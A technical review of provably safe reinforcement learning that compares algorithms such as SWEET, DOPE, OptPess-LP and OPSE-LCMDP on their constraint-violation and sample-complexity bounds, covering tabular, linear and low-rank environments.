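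### Transitions with tiny probabilities

Whether a state counts as potentially unsafe depends on which transitions are possible, regardless of their probability. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the ditch is treated as being as unsafe as one that always leads there. If every action in every state has some such chance of failure, as one might expect of a physical robot, no feasible policy exists and the theorem does not apply. If the agent eventually observed enough of these failures, it would classify even its starting state as potentially unsafe and choose its first action without regard to cost.

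No amount of data can show that a transition is impossible. The guarantee does not require such proof because it allows an expected violation of up to ε, and transitions too rare to appear in the data add little to the expected violation. The returned policy may also use actions that the benchmark excludes, so missing a rare transition cannot make its reward fall short of the benchmark's.

Observing a rare transition can still change the agent's plan abruptly. Suppose a fast action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a flagged state with probability one in a million, while a slow action earns nothing and is always safe. The agent plans to use the fast action until it sees that action fail. After a single failure, it excludes the action permanently, and the planned reward falls from 1 to 0. The agent has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure in a million attempts. Both plans satisfy the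 theorem because the best feasible policy earns 0, but collecting more data has made the agent less useful. Under an expected-cost constraint, the fast action would remain available unless the limit were extremely low.

One remedy would be to ignore transitions with a probability below ε/(SH²). At each step, the agent would ignore at most S next states, with a total probability of at most ε/H². Over H steps, the chance of reaching one of them is at most ε/H, and the violation that follows is at most H, so the expected violation rises by at most ε. However, the agent would have to estimate the probabilities of dangerous transitions, whereas at present it only has to observe a transition once to know that it is possible.

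Because the recursion disregards probabilities, it also works when an opponent influences the transitions, as long as the agent treats an action as safe only when none of the opponent's replies can lead to a potentially unsafe state. Xiong and colleagues use this to extend SUCBVI to two-player games, where the total violation is of order √(ST) + S²ABH² and B is the number of the opponent's actions.

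### Conflicting statements in the two versions

The June 2023 preprint contains several statements that contradict each other. Xiong and colleagues repeat three of them in the version they published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but the proofs show which statements are correct.

The abstract gives a regret bound of √(H³SAT) for SUCBVI, but the theorem gives √(H²SAT). The algorithm counts visits separately for each step, while the proof adds them up as if the counts were pooled over all steps. Adding them separately multiplies the bound by √H, so the abstract's bound is correct for the algorithm as written.

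The pseudocode for SRF-UCRL continues exploring while W is at most ε/2, but in the text, exploration stops once W is at most ε/2. Since W starts at H, the loop as printed would not begin for any ε below 2H. The proof uses the stopping rule in the text.

The introduction also gives the total violation during exploration as ε, but the theorem gives √(ST) + S²AH², which grows as ε shrinks. The figure of ε is plausible only as an average per episode. If exploration takes as long as the bound allows, that average is of order ε/√(H³SA) + ε²/H², well below ε.

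The preprint's definition of a safe result does not specify which policy must have an expected violation of at most ε. The NeurIPS version requires this of every policy that is feasible in the true environment, but that condition always holds because such policies never enter an unsafe state. In both versions, the proof covers every policy that looks feasible given the agent's data, including the one the agent returns, and the definition should presumably do the same.

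### Experiments

Xiong and colleagues compare SRF-UCRL with RF-UCRL in an environment with 11 states and 5 actions. They set the threshold to 0.5 and δ to 0.005, run each algorithm for 500 episodes, and average the results over 100 runs. After each episode, they compute the policy the algorithm would return and plot its reward and expected violation. For SRF-UCRL, the reward approaches that of the best feasible policy and the violation approaches zero. For RF-UCRL, the reward approaches the unconstrained optimum and the violation remains above zero.

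The result for RF-UCRL is unsurprising because the algorithm ignores costs when it plans. A more informative comparison would let RF-UCRL explore without restrictions and then apply SRF-UCRL's safe planning to the data. This would show whether restricting exploration reduces the violation during data collection and whether it delays finding a good policy. The plots for SRF-UCRL show only the violation of the returned policies, not the violation during exploration, which the √(ST) bound limits.

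The experiment is also too short to test the theorem. With 11 states and 5 actions, S²AH² is 605H², while the largest violation possible in 500 episodes is 500H. Xiong and colleagues do not state the horizon, but the bound holds automatically for any value of H. With the theorem's constants, the term SHγ/N also stays above H even if the agent makes the same choice in all 500 episodes. The uncertainty function W would then equal H everywhere, so the agent would have no reason to prefer any action and could not stop for any ε below 2H. Xiong and colleagues do not say whether they used smaller constants.

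A longer experiment runs SUCBVI for 20,000 episodes in a grid with 25 states and 4 directions of movement, where each state has a cost of 0 or 1. It compares SUCBVI with UCBVI, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, and with three algorithms for expected-cost constraints. SUCBVI approaches the reward of the best feasible policy, UCBVI approaches the unconstrained optimum, and the other three approach the best reward under an expected-cost limit. The threshold is 0.5, so every unsafe state exceeds it by 0.5, which makes this grid a favourable case for learning from noisy readings. The experiment does not cover states just above the threshold, where the bounds predict the most violation.

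## What must be known about costs and the safe starting point

SWEET starts with a known cost function and a known safe policy, while SRF-UCRL starts with neither. Most other work on safe exploration assumes something in between. The theorems hold only if the costs measure actual harm and the agent's initial knowledge is correct. Someone has to check both before exploration begins, which also takes data.

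### Where the costs come from

In the simplest case, the agent is given the cost function from the start and only needs to learn the transitions. Huang and colleagues assume this. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, and their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, also receives the reward function in advance. The assumption suits costs that an engineer can calculate, such as the power that each setting of a cellular network draws.

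Otherwise the agent can measure the cost of each state or action when it gets there. SRF-UCRL uses noisy measurements of this kind, as does OptPess-LP, the algorithm from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. In *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), the agent also averages the costs it observes. To predict costs it has never observed, the agent needs an assumption about the form of the cost function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the cost is a linear function of known features with unknown weights.

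An agent that estimates costs has to allow for its errors when it certifies a policy. OptPess-LP does this by replacing the average reading ĉ(s, a) with a pessimistic cost,

ĉ(s, a) + (1 + HS)√(Z/N),

where N is the number of visits to that state and action at that step, Z is a logarithmic factor, and each step can cost up to 1. The 1 in the bracket covers the error in the cost. The HS covers the transitions, because each of the S estimated probabilities can be wrong by √(Z/N) and the cost that follows a next state can be as high as H. With high probability, the expected total of these pessimistic costs in the estimated model is an upper bound on the policy's true cost.

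With 10 states and 20 steps, HS is 200, so not knowing the costs increases the bonus by only 0.5%. An agent that must learn the transitions anyway can therefore learn the costs with almost no extra data, as long as the noise in the readings is moderate. Kitamura et al. and Liu et al. both assume known costs and say their results extend easily to unknown ones. SWEET's exploration would also remain safe if the agent added a bonus for the cost error to its estimate, although the baseline would then take longer to pass its test.

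### Harm that the cost function omits

Suppose that visiting some state causes serious damage but has a cost of 0, because nobody foresaw the damage or the sensor does not register it. Suppose also that a second environment has the same transitions and costs, but the state is harmless there. The agent receives the same data with the same probabilities in both environments, so no algorithm can avoid the state in the first and use it freely in the second.

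A reward-free agent is especially likely to visit such a state, because it seeks out states it has rarely visited. In the earlier example with SAH = 800, if some policy can reach a triple with probability 0.4, the ideal exploration policy reaches it on average in at least one episode out of 2,000. Over 10 million episodes, that is at least 5,000 visits. A constraint on other states does not reduce this number if the route to the harmful state has no cost. The final policy is no safer, since a policy that visits the state in every episode can have a certified cost of 0.

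Small cost errors are easier to handle if the designer knows how large they can be. If every cost is too low by at most b, the true expected cost of an episode with H steps is at most Hb above the modelled cost, so lowering the threshold by Hb restores the guarantee. With 20 steps and b = 0.02, the reduction is 0.4. But the designer cannot learn b by collecting more data. If a sensor always reads 0.02 too low, the average reading converges to a value 0.02 below the true cost.

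A wrong assumption about the form of the cost function can hide harm even when the sensor works. Suppose two states have identical features, but one has cost 0 and the other has cost 1, and 99% of visits are to the harmless one. A linear fit assigns both states a cost of about 0.01, and the confidence interval narrows around this value as data accumulate. An agent that averages the observed costs separately for each state would find the difference.

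### Baselines for expected-cost limits

OptPess-LP and DOPE assume that the agent knows a baseline policy and its exact expected cost. Huang et al. and Kitamura et al. assume only that the agent knows the policy and a lower bound κ on the policy's margin. The difference matters little, because OptPess-LP also works with an upper bound on the baseline's cost.

OptPess-LP plays the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the threshold. After that, it uses only policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. This restriction can exclude the best policy, so the algorithm compensates by increasing the reward bonus by a factor of 1 + 4H/κ. Its regret over K episodes is of order

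(H³/κ)√(S³AK),

plus terms that do not grow with √K.

Like OptPess-LP, DOPE has zero violation with high probability. Its regret, (H³/κ)S√(AK), is smaller by a factor of √S. DOPE keeps a set of transition models compatible with the data and chooses a policy and a model together, so it plans with the most favourable transitions that are still plausible. A dangerous policy could look safe under these transitions, but the bonus DOPE adds to the cost is large enough to cover the difference between the chosen model and the true one.

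Bura and colleagues compared the two algorithms in a small environment with three states and in a model of media streaming, where the agent must limit its use of a fast connection. Neither algorithm violated the constraint, but OptPess-LP kept playing the baseline for much longer and had far higher regret. They conclude that optimism about rewards alone does not make up for pessimism about costs, but that optimism about the model helps.

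The experiment cannot establish this, because each algorithm used its own published confidence intervals, and those of OptPess-LP are much wider. Suppose a deterministic environment has 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, with κ = 4, δ = 0.01 and a billion planned episodes. With its published constants, OptPess-LP has to play the baseline about 150 million times before trying anything else. The bonus in DOPE depends on the estimated variance of each transition, which is zero here, and the baseline would satisfy DOPE's constraint after about 190,000 episodes. However, DOPE does not check for this and plays the baseline for a number of episodes fixed in advance, of order S²AH⁴/κ², which is 4 million here before constants and logarithms. DOPE's narrower intervals also appear to account for the factor of √S in the regret.

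In both bounds, a baseline closer to the limit leads to higher regret. But when Bura and colleagues varied the baseline for DOPE, less cautious baselines gave somewhat lower regret. Each of their baselines was the best policy under a stricter limit, so a less cautious one also performed better on the main objective, and the agent lost less each time it used that baseline. The bounds don't reflect this effect because they cover the worst possible baseline with a given margin.

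Later work has improved the dependence on the horizon but not on the margin. Kitamura and colleagues list a finite-state algorithm with regret (1/κ)√(S²AH⁵K), a factor of √H below DOPE. Their own algorithm extends zero violation to linear environments. In all the zero-violation algorithms they cite, 1/κ multiplies √K. The lower bound they quote, for problems with a single step, is the larger of √(AK) and 1/κ². A small margin therefore makes some extra regret unavoidable, but nobody has shown that this extra regret must grow with the number of episodes.

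OptPess-PrimalDual, from the same paper as OptPess-LP, doesn't need a known safe policy to start from, only a number c⁰ below τ that some policy is known to achieve. It estimates costs optimistically and lowers the threshold by an amount that shrinks over time. Its total violation has a bound that does not depend on K, although safe episodes may offset unsafe ones in that total. The bound can still be very large. With τ = 5 and c⁰ = 1 in an environment of the size above, its main term is about 600 million units of cost, ignoring constants and logarithms.

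Some environments have a structure that makes a safe baseline policy easy to construct. Bura and colleagues describe an earlier method, AlwaysSafe, for problems in which the features relevant to safety can be separated from the rest. AlwaysSafe had no violations in their experiment, but it has no regret guarantee.

### Safe actions and safe subgraphs

Under a step-wise constraint, the strongest common assumption is that the agent knows a safe action in every state. For each state, SLUCB-QVI (Amani and colleagues) computes a set of actions that, with high probability, are all safe. The agent then plays the action with the highest optimistic value in the set for its current state. Because it knows a safe action in every state, it always has something to play. A baseline policy offers less protection, since it may be safe only in the states it normally visits.

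Knowing a safe action can also allow exploration from the first episode. Suppose the cost of an action is the inner product of its feature vector with an unknown weight vector of length at most 1. If the safe action has cost 0.1 and the limit is 0.3, every action whose feature vector is within 0.2 of the safe action's is also safe, so the agent can try these actions immediately. Kitamura and colleagues point out that this technique does not transfer easily to limits on a whole episode, because such limits apply to policies, and a policy may not correspond to a single vector.

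If every state has a safe action, SRF-UCRL has no potentially unsafe states to find. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi and colleagues, 2023) allows unsafe states as well as unsafe actions, so potentially unsafe states can exist. Its algorithm, LSVI-NEW, keeps the agent inside safe subgraphs, which are parts of the graph of states and transitions. According to Xiong and colleagues, the underlying assumption is that a subgraph of states and actions is known.

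In the earlier car example, an agent that knows which transitions are possible, and that the ditch is unsafe, can rule out turning onto the ice at step 1 before ever sliding. SRF-UCRL can rule it out only after both braking and steering have ended in the ditch. LSVI-NEW still has to learn the safety costs, and poor estimates for a later step can prevent it from using an action that is safe now. It therefore adds one bonus for uncertain transitions and another for parts of the graph further ahead.

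If the agent knows a safe action in every state, those actions form a safe subgraph that contains all states. A safe subgraph that contains the starting state gives a policy that never violates the step-wise constraint. Neither implication holds in reverse, so knowing a safe action in every state is the strongest of these assumptions. In continuous control, an initial set of safe states plays a similar role.

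In the table, "none" means no violation with high probability.

| Algorithm | Cost function | Known at the start | Constraint | Violation while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | noisy readings | baseline and its exact cost, or an upper bound | expected cost | none |
| DOPE | observed on visits | baseline and its exact cost | expected cost | none |
| SWEET | known | baseline and κ | expected cost | none |
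| OPSE-LCMDP | known | baseline and κ | expected cost | none |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | noisy readings | a cost below τ that some policy achieves | expected cost | net total independent of K |
| SLUCB-QVI | linear, unknown weights | a safe action in every state | step-wise | none |
| LSVI-NEW | learned from data | a subgraph of states and actions | step-wise | none |
| SRF-UCRL | noisy readings | only that a feasible policy exists | step-wise | about √(ST) + S²AH² |

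### Certifying a baseline from logs

When the baseline is an existing controller, its logs can provide κ. Suppose that the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true expected cost exceeds the average over n independent episodes by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). For t = 0.05 and 99% confidence, this requires

n = ln(100)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 920 episodes.

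If the average cost in the logs is 0.10 and τ is 0.3, the operator can set κ to 0.15. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 23,000 episodes.

The zero-violation guarantee does not cover these episodes, because they take place before exploration starts. An operator who runs a new policy to certify it plays 920 episodes without knowing whether the policy is safe. The 1% chance that the certificate is wrong adds to the failure probability δ of the exploration.

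Fewer episodes are enough if none of them had any cost. If the expected cost were above 0.05, at least 5% of episodes would have some cost, and the probability of seeing none in 90 episodes would be below 1%. This helps when accidents are rare, but strict limits still need long logs. If τ is 0.001, about 4,600 episodes without an incident show that the baseline meets the limit, but with no margin. Showing a margin of half the limit takes about 9,200 episodes.

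The calculation assumes that the policy stayed the same throughout and that the logs include every episode, even those that ended early in an accident. It also assumes that the operator tested only one policy. Choosing the best of 100 candidates from their logs requires about 1,840 episodes for each instead of 920, because one of the 100 may look safe by chance.

A baseline that imitates a human expert needs its own certificate, because the expert's logs record the expert's behavior, not the baseline's. If the baseline chooses a different action from the expert with probability 0.01 at each step, it behaves differently in up to 20% of 20-step episodes. Its expected cost may then be higher by as much as 0.2.

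The agent can also estimate the margin by replaying the baseline. An appendix to *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* describes a procedure that stops once the average cost is clearly below τ, and bounds the number of replays by about 16 log(2K/δ)/(Hκ²). For 20 steps, κ = 4, a million planned episodes and δ = 0.01, this is about two episodes. That cannot be right, because its confidence interval shrinks as the horizon grows, although the total cost of an episode can vary over a range of H. Correcting this replaces 1/H with H² and gives about 7,600 episodes. That is still few compared with the 4 million baseline episodes in the bound for DOPE, so Kitamura and colleagues are right to call the overhead small.

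This procedure assumes the baseline policy is already known to be safe and measures only its margin. If the baseline's expected cost is above τ, the stopping condition almost certainly never holds, and the agent replays the unsafe policy until its episodes run out.

### When the stated margin is wrong

The effect of overstating κ depends on whether the baseline still meets the limit. SWEET leaves the baseline once the baseline's estimated cost plus uncertainty falls below τ − κ/2. As long as the uncertainty is a valid bound, this sum never falls below the baseline's true cost. For example, if τ is 0.3 and the operator states κ = 0.2, the sum must fall below 0.2 before SWEET leaves the baseline.

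- If the true cost is 0.15, the baseline eventually passes. Its uncertainty has to fall below 0.025 to ensure this, instead of 0.05 for a true cost of 0.1, so the bound on the number of baseline episodes is about four times as large.
- If the true cost is 0.22, the baseline never passes. The agent remains safe but never explores.
- If the true cost is 0.35, the baseline never passes either, and the agent violates the constraint in every episode.

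The last case is the most serious because the agent's own data would eventually show that the baseline is unsafe, but SWEET has no rule for acting on this. An operator could add a rule to stop if the estimated cost minus the uncertainty exceeds τ − κ, since the stated margin must then be wrong. In the last case, this rule would apply by the time the uncertainty falls below 0.125, and checking it requires no additional episodes.

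OptPess-LP can get stuck in the same way. DOPE plays the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, so an unsafe baseline causes violations only during that period. But this number is proportional to 1/κ², so if the true margin is half the stated one, the agent plays the baseline for only a quarter of the episodes needed for the bound. There may then be no policy that satisfies its pessimistic constraint, and the published algorithm does not specify what to do next.

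### When the environment has changed

A correct certificate can become wrong if the environment changes after the logs were recorded. Suppose the change shifts at most a fraction d of the next-state probability for each state and action. An episode in the new environment then differs from one in the old with probability at most Hd, so the baseline's expected cost rises by at most Hd when costs are scaled so that an episode costs at most 1. With H = 20 steps, a change of d = 0.01 can use up a margin of 0.2.

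If the operator used the logs only to set κ, the consequences are the same as for an overstated margin. The agent learns the transitions from new data, so it doesn't certify any other policy by mistake.

The danger is greater if the agent also uses the logs to estimate transitions, which an operator might want so that the agent can spend less time replaying the baseline. Suppose an action led to an accident in 1% of 10,000 logged attempts, and the true rate has since risen to 10%. After 100 new attempts with 10 accidents, the combined estimate is 1.1%, with a 99% upper confidence bound of about 2.6%. The agent could certify a policy that relies on this action, although the action's true accident rate is about four times that bound. Even after 10,000 new attempts, the combined estimate would be only 5.5%. Starting the visit counts from zero avoids this error, but the agent then has to replay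 the baseline as often as if there were no logs.

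## Linear and low-rank environments

Most of the bounds so far grow with the number of states, S. If a state consists of 20 on–off sensor readings, S is about a million, and with 4 actions, S²A is about 4 trillion. An agent can learn from far less data if different states behave in related ways. Linear and low-rank environments are two models of such relations, and their bounds do not contain S.

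### Why the number of states drops out

In a linear MDP, a known function φ describes each state-action pair by a vector of d numbers, its features. The transition probabilities are linear in the features:

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(s′)⟩.

The agent knows φ but not the vectors μₕ(s′). Rewards and costs must also be linear in the features, so a reward-free guarantee for this model covers only rewards of that form.

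Suppose that d = 2 and that the two features are never negative and always sum to 1. Each next state is then drawn from a mixture of two fixed distributions. For a state-action pair with features (0.7, 0.3), the next state comes from the first distribution with probability 0.7 and from the second with probability 0.3. To plan, the agent only needs the average value of the next state under each distribution, which is two numbers per step regardless of how many states there are. Every transition helps to estimate these numbers.

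In general, the expected value of the next state is ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩ for some vector w of d weights, which the agent estimates by least-squares regression. Its uncertainty about a pair with features φ is

β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ = I + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the feature vectors the agent has seen at that step, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the width of the confidence interval. In a tabular environment, each state-action pair can have its own coordinate, which gives d = SA and an uncertainty of β/√(1 + N) after N visits. When pairs share features, a visit to one also reduces the uncertainty about the others.

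The linear assumption is strong. In a grid with deterministic moves, the number of features d must be at least the number of cells the agent can move to, because d features can produce at most d linearly independent next-state distributions. The assumption reduces the data needed only where the next-state distributions are mixtures of a few shared distributions.

Under the weaker assumption that only the optimal policy's action values are linear in the features, a reward-free agent may need exponentially many episodes, even if every transition is deterministic. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In such deterministic environments, an agent that knows its reward or can query a simulator needs only polynomially many samples.

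### Unconstrained exploration with known features

Wang and colleagues also gave the first reward-free algorithm for linear MDPs. In each episode, the agent uses its current uncertainty, divided by H, as an artificial reward and plans optimistically to maximize it. This leads the agent towards feature combinations it has rarely seen.

A short calculation gives the approximate number of episodes, with rewards of up to 1 per step. Over K episodes, the values of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ at one step add up to only about d, without logarithms. This plays the same role as the slowly growing sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … in the tabular case. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average uncertainty over the H steps of an episode is then about βH√(d/K), and reducing it to ε takes

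K ≈ β²H²d/ε² episodes.

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues has a bound of d³H⁶/ε². Its β is of order dH, which would give d³H⁴/ε², but dividing the artificial reward by H makes exploration too cautious and adds a factor of H². An appendix to *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (2021) removes this factor by using a different artificial reward.

The remaining excess is in β. The agent's regression uses next-step value estimates computed from the same data, so the confidence interval has to hold for every value function the data could produce. Hu, Chen and Huang (2023), in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs*, avoid this excess. Their agent gives less weight to high-variance observations, and its exploration bonus is large enough to keep the value estimates from exploration above those used in planning. Their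 bound is d²H⁴/ε², the rate that a β of order H√d would give.

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, had already reached d² with a different method. Their algorithm groups feature vectors by how easily a policy can reach them. No policy reaches group i with probability above 2 × 2⁻ⁱ, so the algorithm allows an uncertainty proportional to 2ⁱε there. With their constants, each of the m groups contributes at most ε/(4Hm) to the error at each step, so the total over all groups and steps is at most ε/4. This is a graded version of Jin and colleagues' rule for ignoring states that are hard to reach.

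The table gives the leading terms without logarithmic factors. The last column assumes rewards of at most 1/H per step.

| Result | At most 1 per step | At most 1 per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | d³H⁶/ε² | d³H⁴/ε² |
| *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* | d³H⁴/ε² | d³H²/ε² |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues, upper bound | d²H⁵/ε² | d²H³/ε² |
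| Hu and colleagues, upper bound | d²H⁴/ε² | d²H²/ε² |
| Hu and colleagues, lower bound | d²H³/ε² | d²H/ε² |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues, lower bound | d²H²/ε² | d²/ε² |

The upper bound of Wagenmaker and colleagues also has a term of order d^(9/2)H⁶/ε. With d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 1, this term is about 6,300 times the leading one, so the leading term dominates only when ε is very small.

Their lower bound also applies to agents that know the reward from the start. An unknown reward therefore adds no factor of d in the worst case for linear MDPs, although it adds a factor of S in tabular environments. The two results are consistent because tabular environments are a special case of linear MDPs, with d = SA, in which knowing the reward helps more. When the reward is known, learning in a tabular environment takes a number of episodes proportional to d rather than d².

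### Learning the features

In a linear MDP, a designer has to supply the features φ, and good features may be hard to find. A low-rank MDP has the same formula for the transition probabilities, but the agent must learn both φ and μ. It is given a set of candidate functions for each. Huang and colleagues assume that these sets contain the true φ and μ, an assumption called realizability. The sets can be large because the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of their size.

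Unknown features make the uncertainty estimate unreliable. Suppose the agent has always taken action 1 in some states. A model that gives action 2 the same features as action 1 fits these data perfectly, so the agent may assign action 2 low uncertainty without having tried it. In a linear MDP, the known features would distinguish the two actions.

Algorithms for low-rank MDPs therefore add random actions. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents RAFFLE, in which the agent follows its exploration policy up to some step and then takes two uniformly random actions in a row. When total reward is at most 1 per episode, as in the rest of the low-rank results, RAFFLE needs about H³d²A(d² + A)/ε² episodes. An earlier algorithm, FLAMBE, had a bound of H²²d⁷A⁹/ε¹⁰.

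Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order HdA/ε². The number of actions, A, appears in the bound because the agent has to try the actions to learn their features. When the features are known, at most d actions with linearly independent features determine what all the others do.

They compare their lower bound with the upper bound of Wang and colleagues, which is d³H⁴/ε² on this scale, and conclude that low-rank environments are strictly harder than linear ones. The comparison shows a difference only if the number of actions, A, exceeds d²H³, which is 200,000 for d = 5 and H = 20. With the later bound of Hu and colleagues, A only has to exceed dH, which is 100 for the same d and H.

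### How Low-rank-SWEET explores

Random actions are a problem for an agent that has to stay safe. Low-rank-SWEET, the second algorithm of Huang and colleagues, makes them rare enough for the baseline margin κ to cover their cost. It follows the SWEET framework, so the agent plays the baseline until its data certify other policies. Each iteration has four parts:

1. **Data collection.** The agent plays H episodes with its current policy, one for each step h. In the episode for step h, it replaces the policy's action with a uniformly random one with probability κ/6 at step h − 1, and independently with probability κ/6 at step h.
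2. **Model fitting.** For each step, it chooses the candidates φ̂ and μ̂ that maximise the sum of log⟨φ̂(s, a), μ̂(s′)⟩ over all recorded transitions. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, since it selects the model that gives the data the highest probability.
3. **Bonus.** It computes α̂√(φ̂ᵀÛ⁻¹φ̂) for each state-action pair, where α̂ is a constant and Û is built like Λ, but from the learned features.
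4. **Choice of policy.** The uncertainty of a policy is its truncated total of these bonuses in the fitted model, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n after n iterations. The agent selects the certified policy with the highest uncertainty.

Part 4 needs the extra term because the bonus at a single pair may be wrong when the learned features are wrong. The bound holds for the expected total over an episode.

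Two random actions, each taken with probability κ/6, can raise the expected cost by at most κ/3, so the agent certifies a policy only if the policy's estimated cost plus uncertainty is at most τ − κ/3. For τ = 0.3 and κ = 0.2, this limit is about 0.233. The agent stops relying on the baseline once the baseline's estimated cost plus uncertainty is below τ − 2κ/3, or about 0.167.

The agent takes the random actions without regard to cost, starting in the first episode. In this example, about one episode in 15 contains at least one random action, and any of these actions may cause an accident. The guarantee still holds because it limits only the expected cost.

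### Why the baseline margin matters more

The theorem sets

𝔘 = min{ε/2, Δ_min/2, εΔ_min/5, τ/6, κ/24}

and stops exploration when no certified policy has an uncertainty above Δ𝔘/3. The guarantees of safety and near-optimality are the same as for Tabular-SWEET. Exploration takes at most about

H³d⁴A²/(κ²Δ²𝔘²) + H³d⁴A²/κ⁴

episodes, multiplied by log(1/δ) and further logarithmic factors.

Unlike in Tabular-SWEET, κ affects the leading term here even when ε is small, probably because of the random actions. If κ = 0.05, the agent randomises a given step with probability 1/120. It randomises both steps in about one episode in 14,400, whereas RAFFLE does so in every episode. With 4 actions to choose from, the random draws produce a particular pair of actions about once in 230,000 episodes. The agent's policy also supplies data, but only on the actions it chooses.

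The bound has the form this reasoning predicts. Transferring accuracy from the data to a policy that chooses other actions requires dividing by the probability that the data contain those actions. This probability is 1/A for a uniformly random action, but it may be only κ/(6A) with occasional randomisation. Over two steps, A² becomes 36A²/κ². The baseline's uncertainty also has to fall to the order of κ before the agent can leave the baseline, which gives the other 1/κ² in the second term.

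Reducing κ from 0.2 to 0.05 thus multiplies the leading term by 16 and the second term by 256. Restarting the algorithm with a better baseline could avoid much of this increase. Once every policy's uncertainty is below Δ/4, the agent can find a policy whose certified cost is at least Δ/2 below the threshold. With that policy as the new baseline, the agent could randomise more often, and Δ would replace κ in the leading term. The number of episodes needed for the first run would not depend on ε.

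Without a constraint, the bound is H³d⁴A²/ε². Huang and colleagues note that this improved on the best results for unconstrained low-rank exploration at the time. RAFFLE has since improved the bound by a factor of d²A/(d² + A), which is about 3.4 for d = 5 and A = 4. Low-rank-SWEET uses the same truncated value function as the tabular version, so the gap in the concavity proof also affects its guarantee of near-optimal planning.

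### Whether the agent can compute its policy

The theorem bounds the number of episodes but not the computing time. Huang and colleagues assume an oracle that returns the maximum-likelihood estimates φ̂ and μ̂, however long the search takes. Fitting both together is generally a non-convex problem because the model multiplies one by the other.

The agent must also find the most uncertain certified policy, and Huang and colleagues give no method for this. The tabular version has the same problem, but here there may be infinitely many states, so the agent cannot list them.

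*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) analyses which of these subproblems are hard in low-rank MDPs. Estimating a given policy's value reduces to regression, whereas planning oracles must solve strictly more complex optimisation problems. The paper therefore aims for an algorithm that uses only supervised learning. Low-rank-SWEET requires planning with a safety constraint, so its sample bound does not show that the algorithm can run in a reasonable time.

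### Zero violation with a known reward

Known features make efficient computation possible, at least for a fixed reward. Kitamura and colleagues prove this for OPSE-LCMDP in linear environments with a single constraint, a known safe policy and costs of up to 1 per step. With high probability, the policy in every episode meets the limit on expected cost. The regret over K episodes is at most of order

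H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/κ² + (H⁴/κ)√(d⁵K).

The first term is the regret of a standard algorithm for unconstrained linear MDPs. The second comes from the episodes spent running the safe policy, and the third from being cautious about costs.

The agent plays the safe policy only while it is uncertain about that policy's cost. Each such episode adds at least about κ to the total uncertainty, measured in units of cost. Over N such episodes, this total grows at most as βH√(dN), by the same calculation as for unconstrained exploration. Hence N is at most about β²H²d/κ², which is d³H⁴/κ² when β is of order dH. The bound also has a factor logarithmic in K, so longer runs need hardly any more safe episodes.

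The bounds can still be very large. With d = 10, H = 20 and κ = 4, the bound allows about 10 million episodes of the safe policy, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last term of the regret bound falls below the largest possible regret, HK, only after about 400 billion episodes.

In experiments on several linear environments, Kitamura and colleagues found no constraint violations and regret that grew more slowly than K. An earlier algorithm for linear environments by Ghosh and colleagues violated the constraint.

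### Combining optimism and pessimism

Like OptPess-LP, OPSE-LCMDP is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs, and it needs an extra exploration bonus because the pessimistic cost test can exclude the best policy. To see how large this bonus must be, suppose the best policy has an expected total cost bonus of x. Once the agent is confident about the safe policy, a mixture of the two policies that gives the best policy a weight of κ/(κ + 4x) passes the test. This mixture loses at most 4xH/(κ + 4x) of reward relative to the best policy. If the agent adds 4H/κ times the cost bonus to the reward, the mixture gains at least that amount, so its estimated reward is at least as high as the best policy's true reward. With H = 20, κ = 4 and x = 1, the weight is one half, the loss is at most 10 and the gain is at least 10.

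The agent still has to find a policy that maximises this optimistic objective under the pessimistic constraint. Linear programming over occupancy measures can do this in small environments, but the program grows with the number of states. Fixing a weight λ on cost and solving an unconstrained problem does not work directly, because the usual proof that some λ solves the constrained problem requires values to be linear in the occupancy measure. The agent clips its value estimates to keep errors from pushing them outside the possible range, and the clipped values are no longer linear. Ghosh and colleagues' method can take time of order K^H, which is 10⁶⁰ for 1,000 episodes of 20 steps.

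Kitamura and colleagues instead use a softmax policy, which takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp[(optimistic reward + extra bonus − λ × pessimistic cost)/η],

where η is a small positive number called the temperature. The agent works backwards from the last step and computes these probabilities from the features. In each episode it does the following:

1. It tests the softmax policy with the largest allowed λ, which puts the most weight on safety. If even this policy fails the pessimistic test, the agent plays the known safe policy.
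2. Otherwise, it tests the policy with λ = 0 and plays it if it passes.
3. If that policy fails, the agent repeatedly halves the interval between a λ that fails and a larger one that passes. It then plays the policy for the larger value.

The softmax makes the policy change continuously with λ. In the earlier two-action example, a planner that maximises reward minus λ times cost switches from one action to the other at λ = 5. A softmax policy with exact values takes each action half the time at λ = 5, which meets the cost limit of 0.3 exactly. With η = 0.01, raising λ to 5.1 reduces the share of the higher-cost action to 12%.

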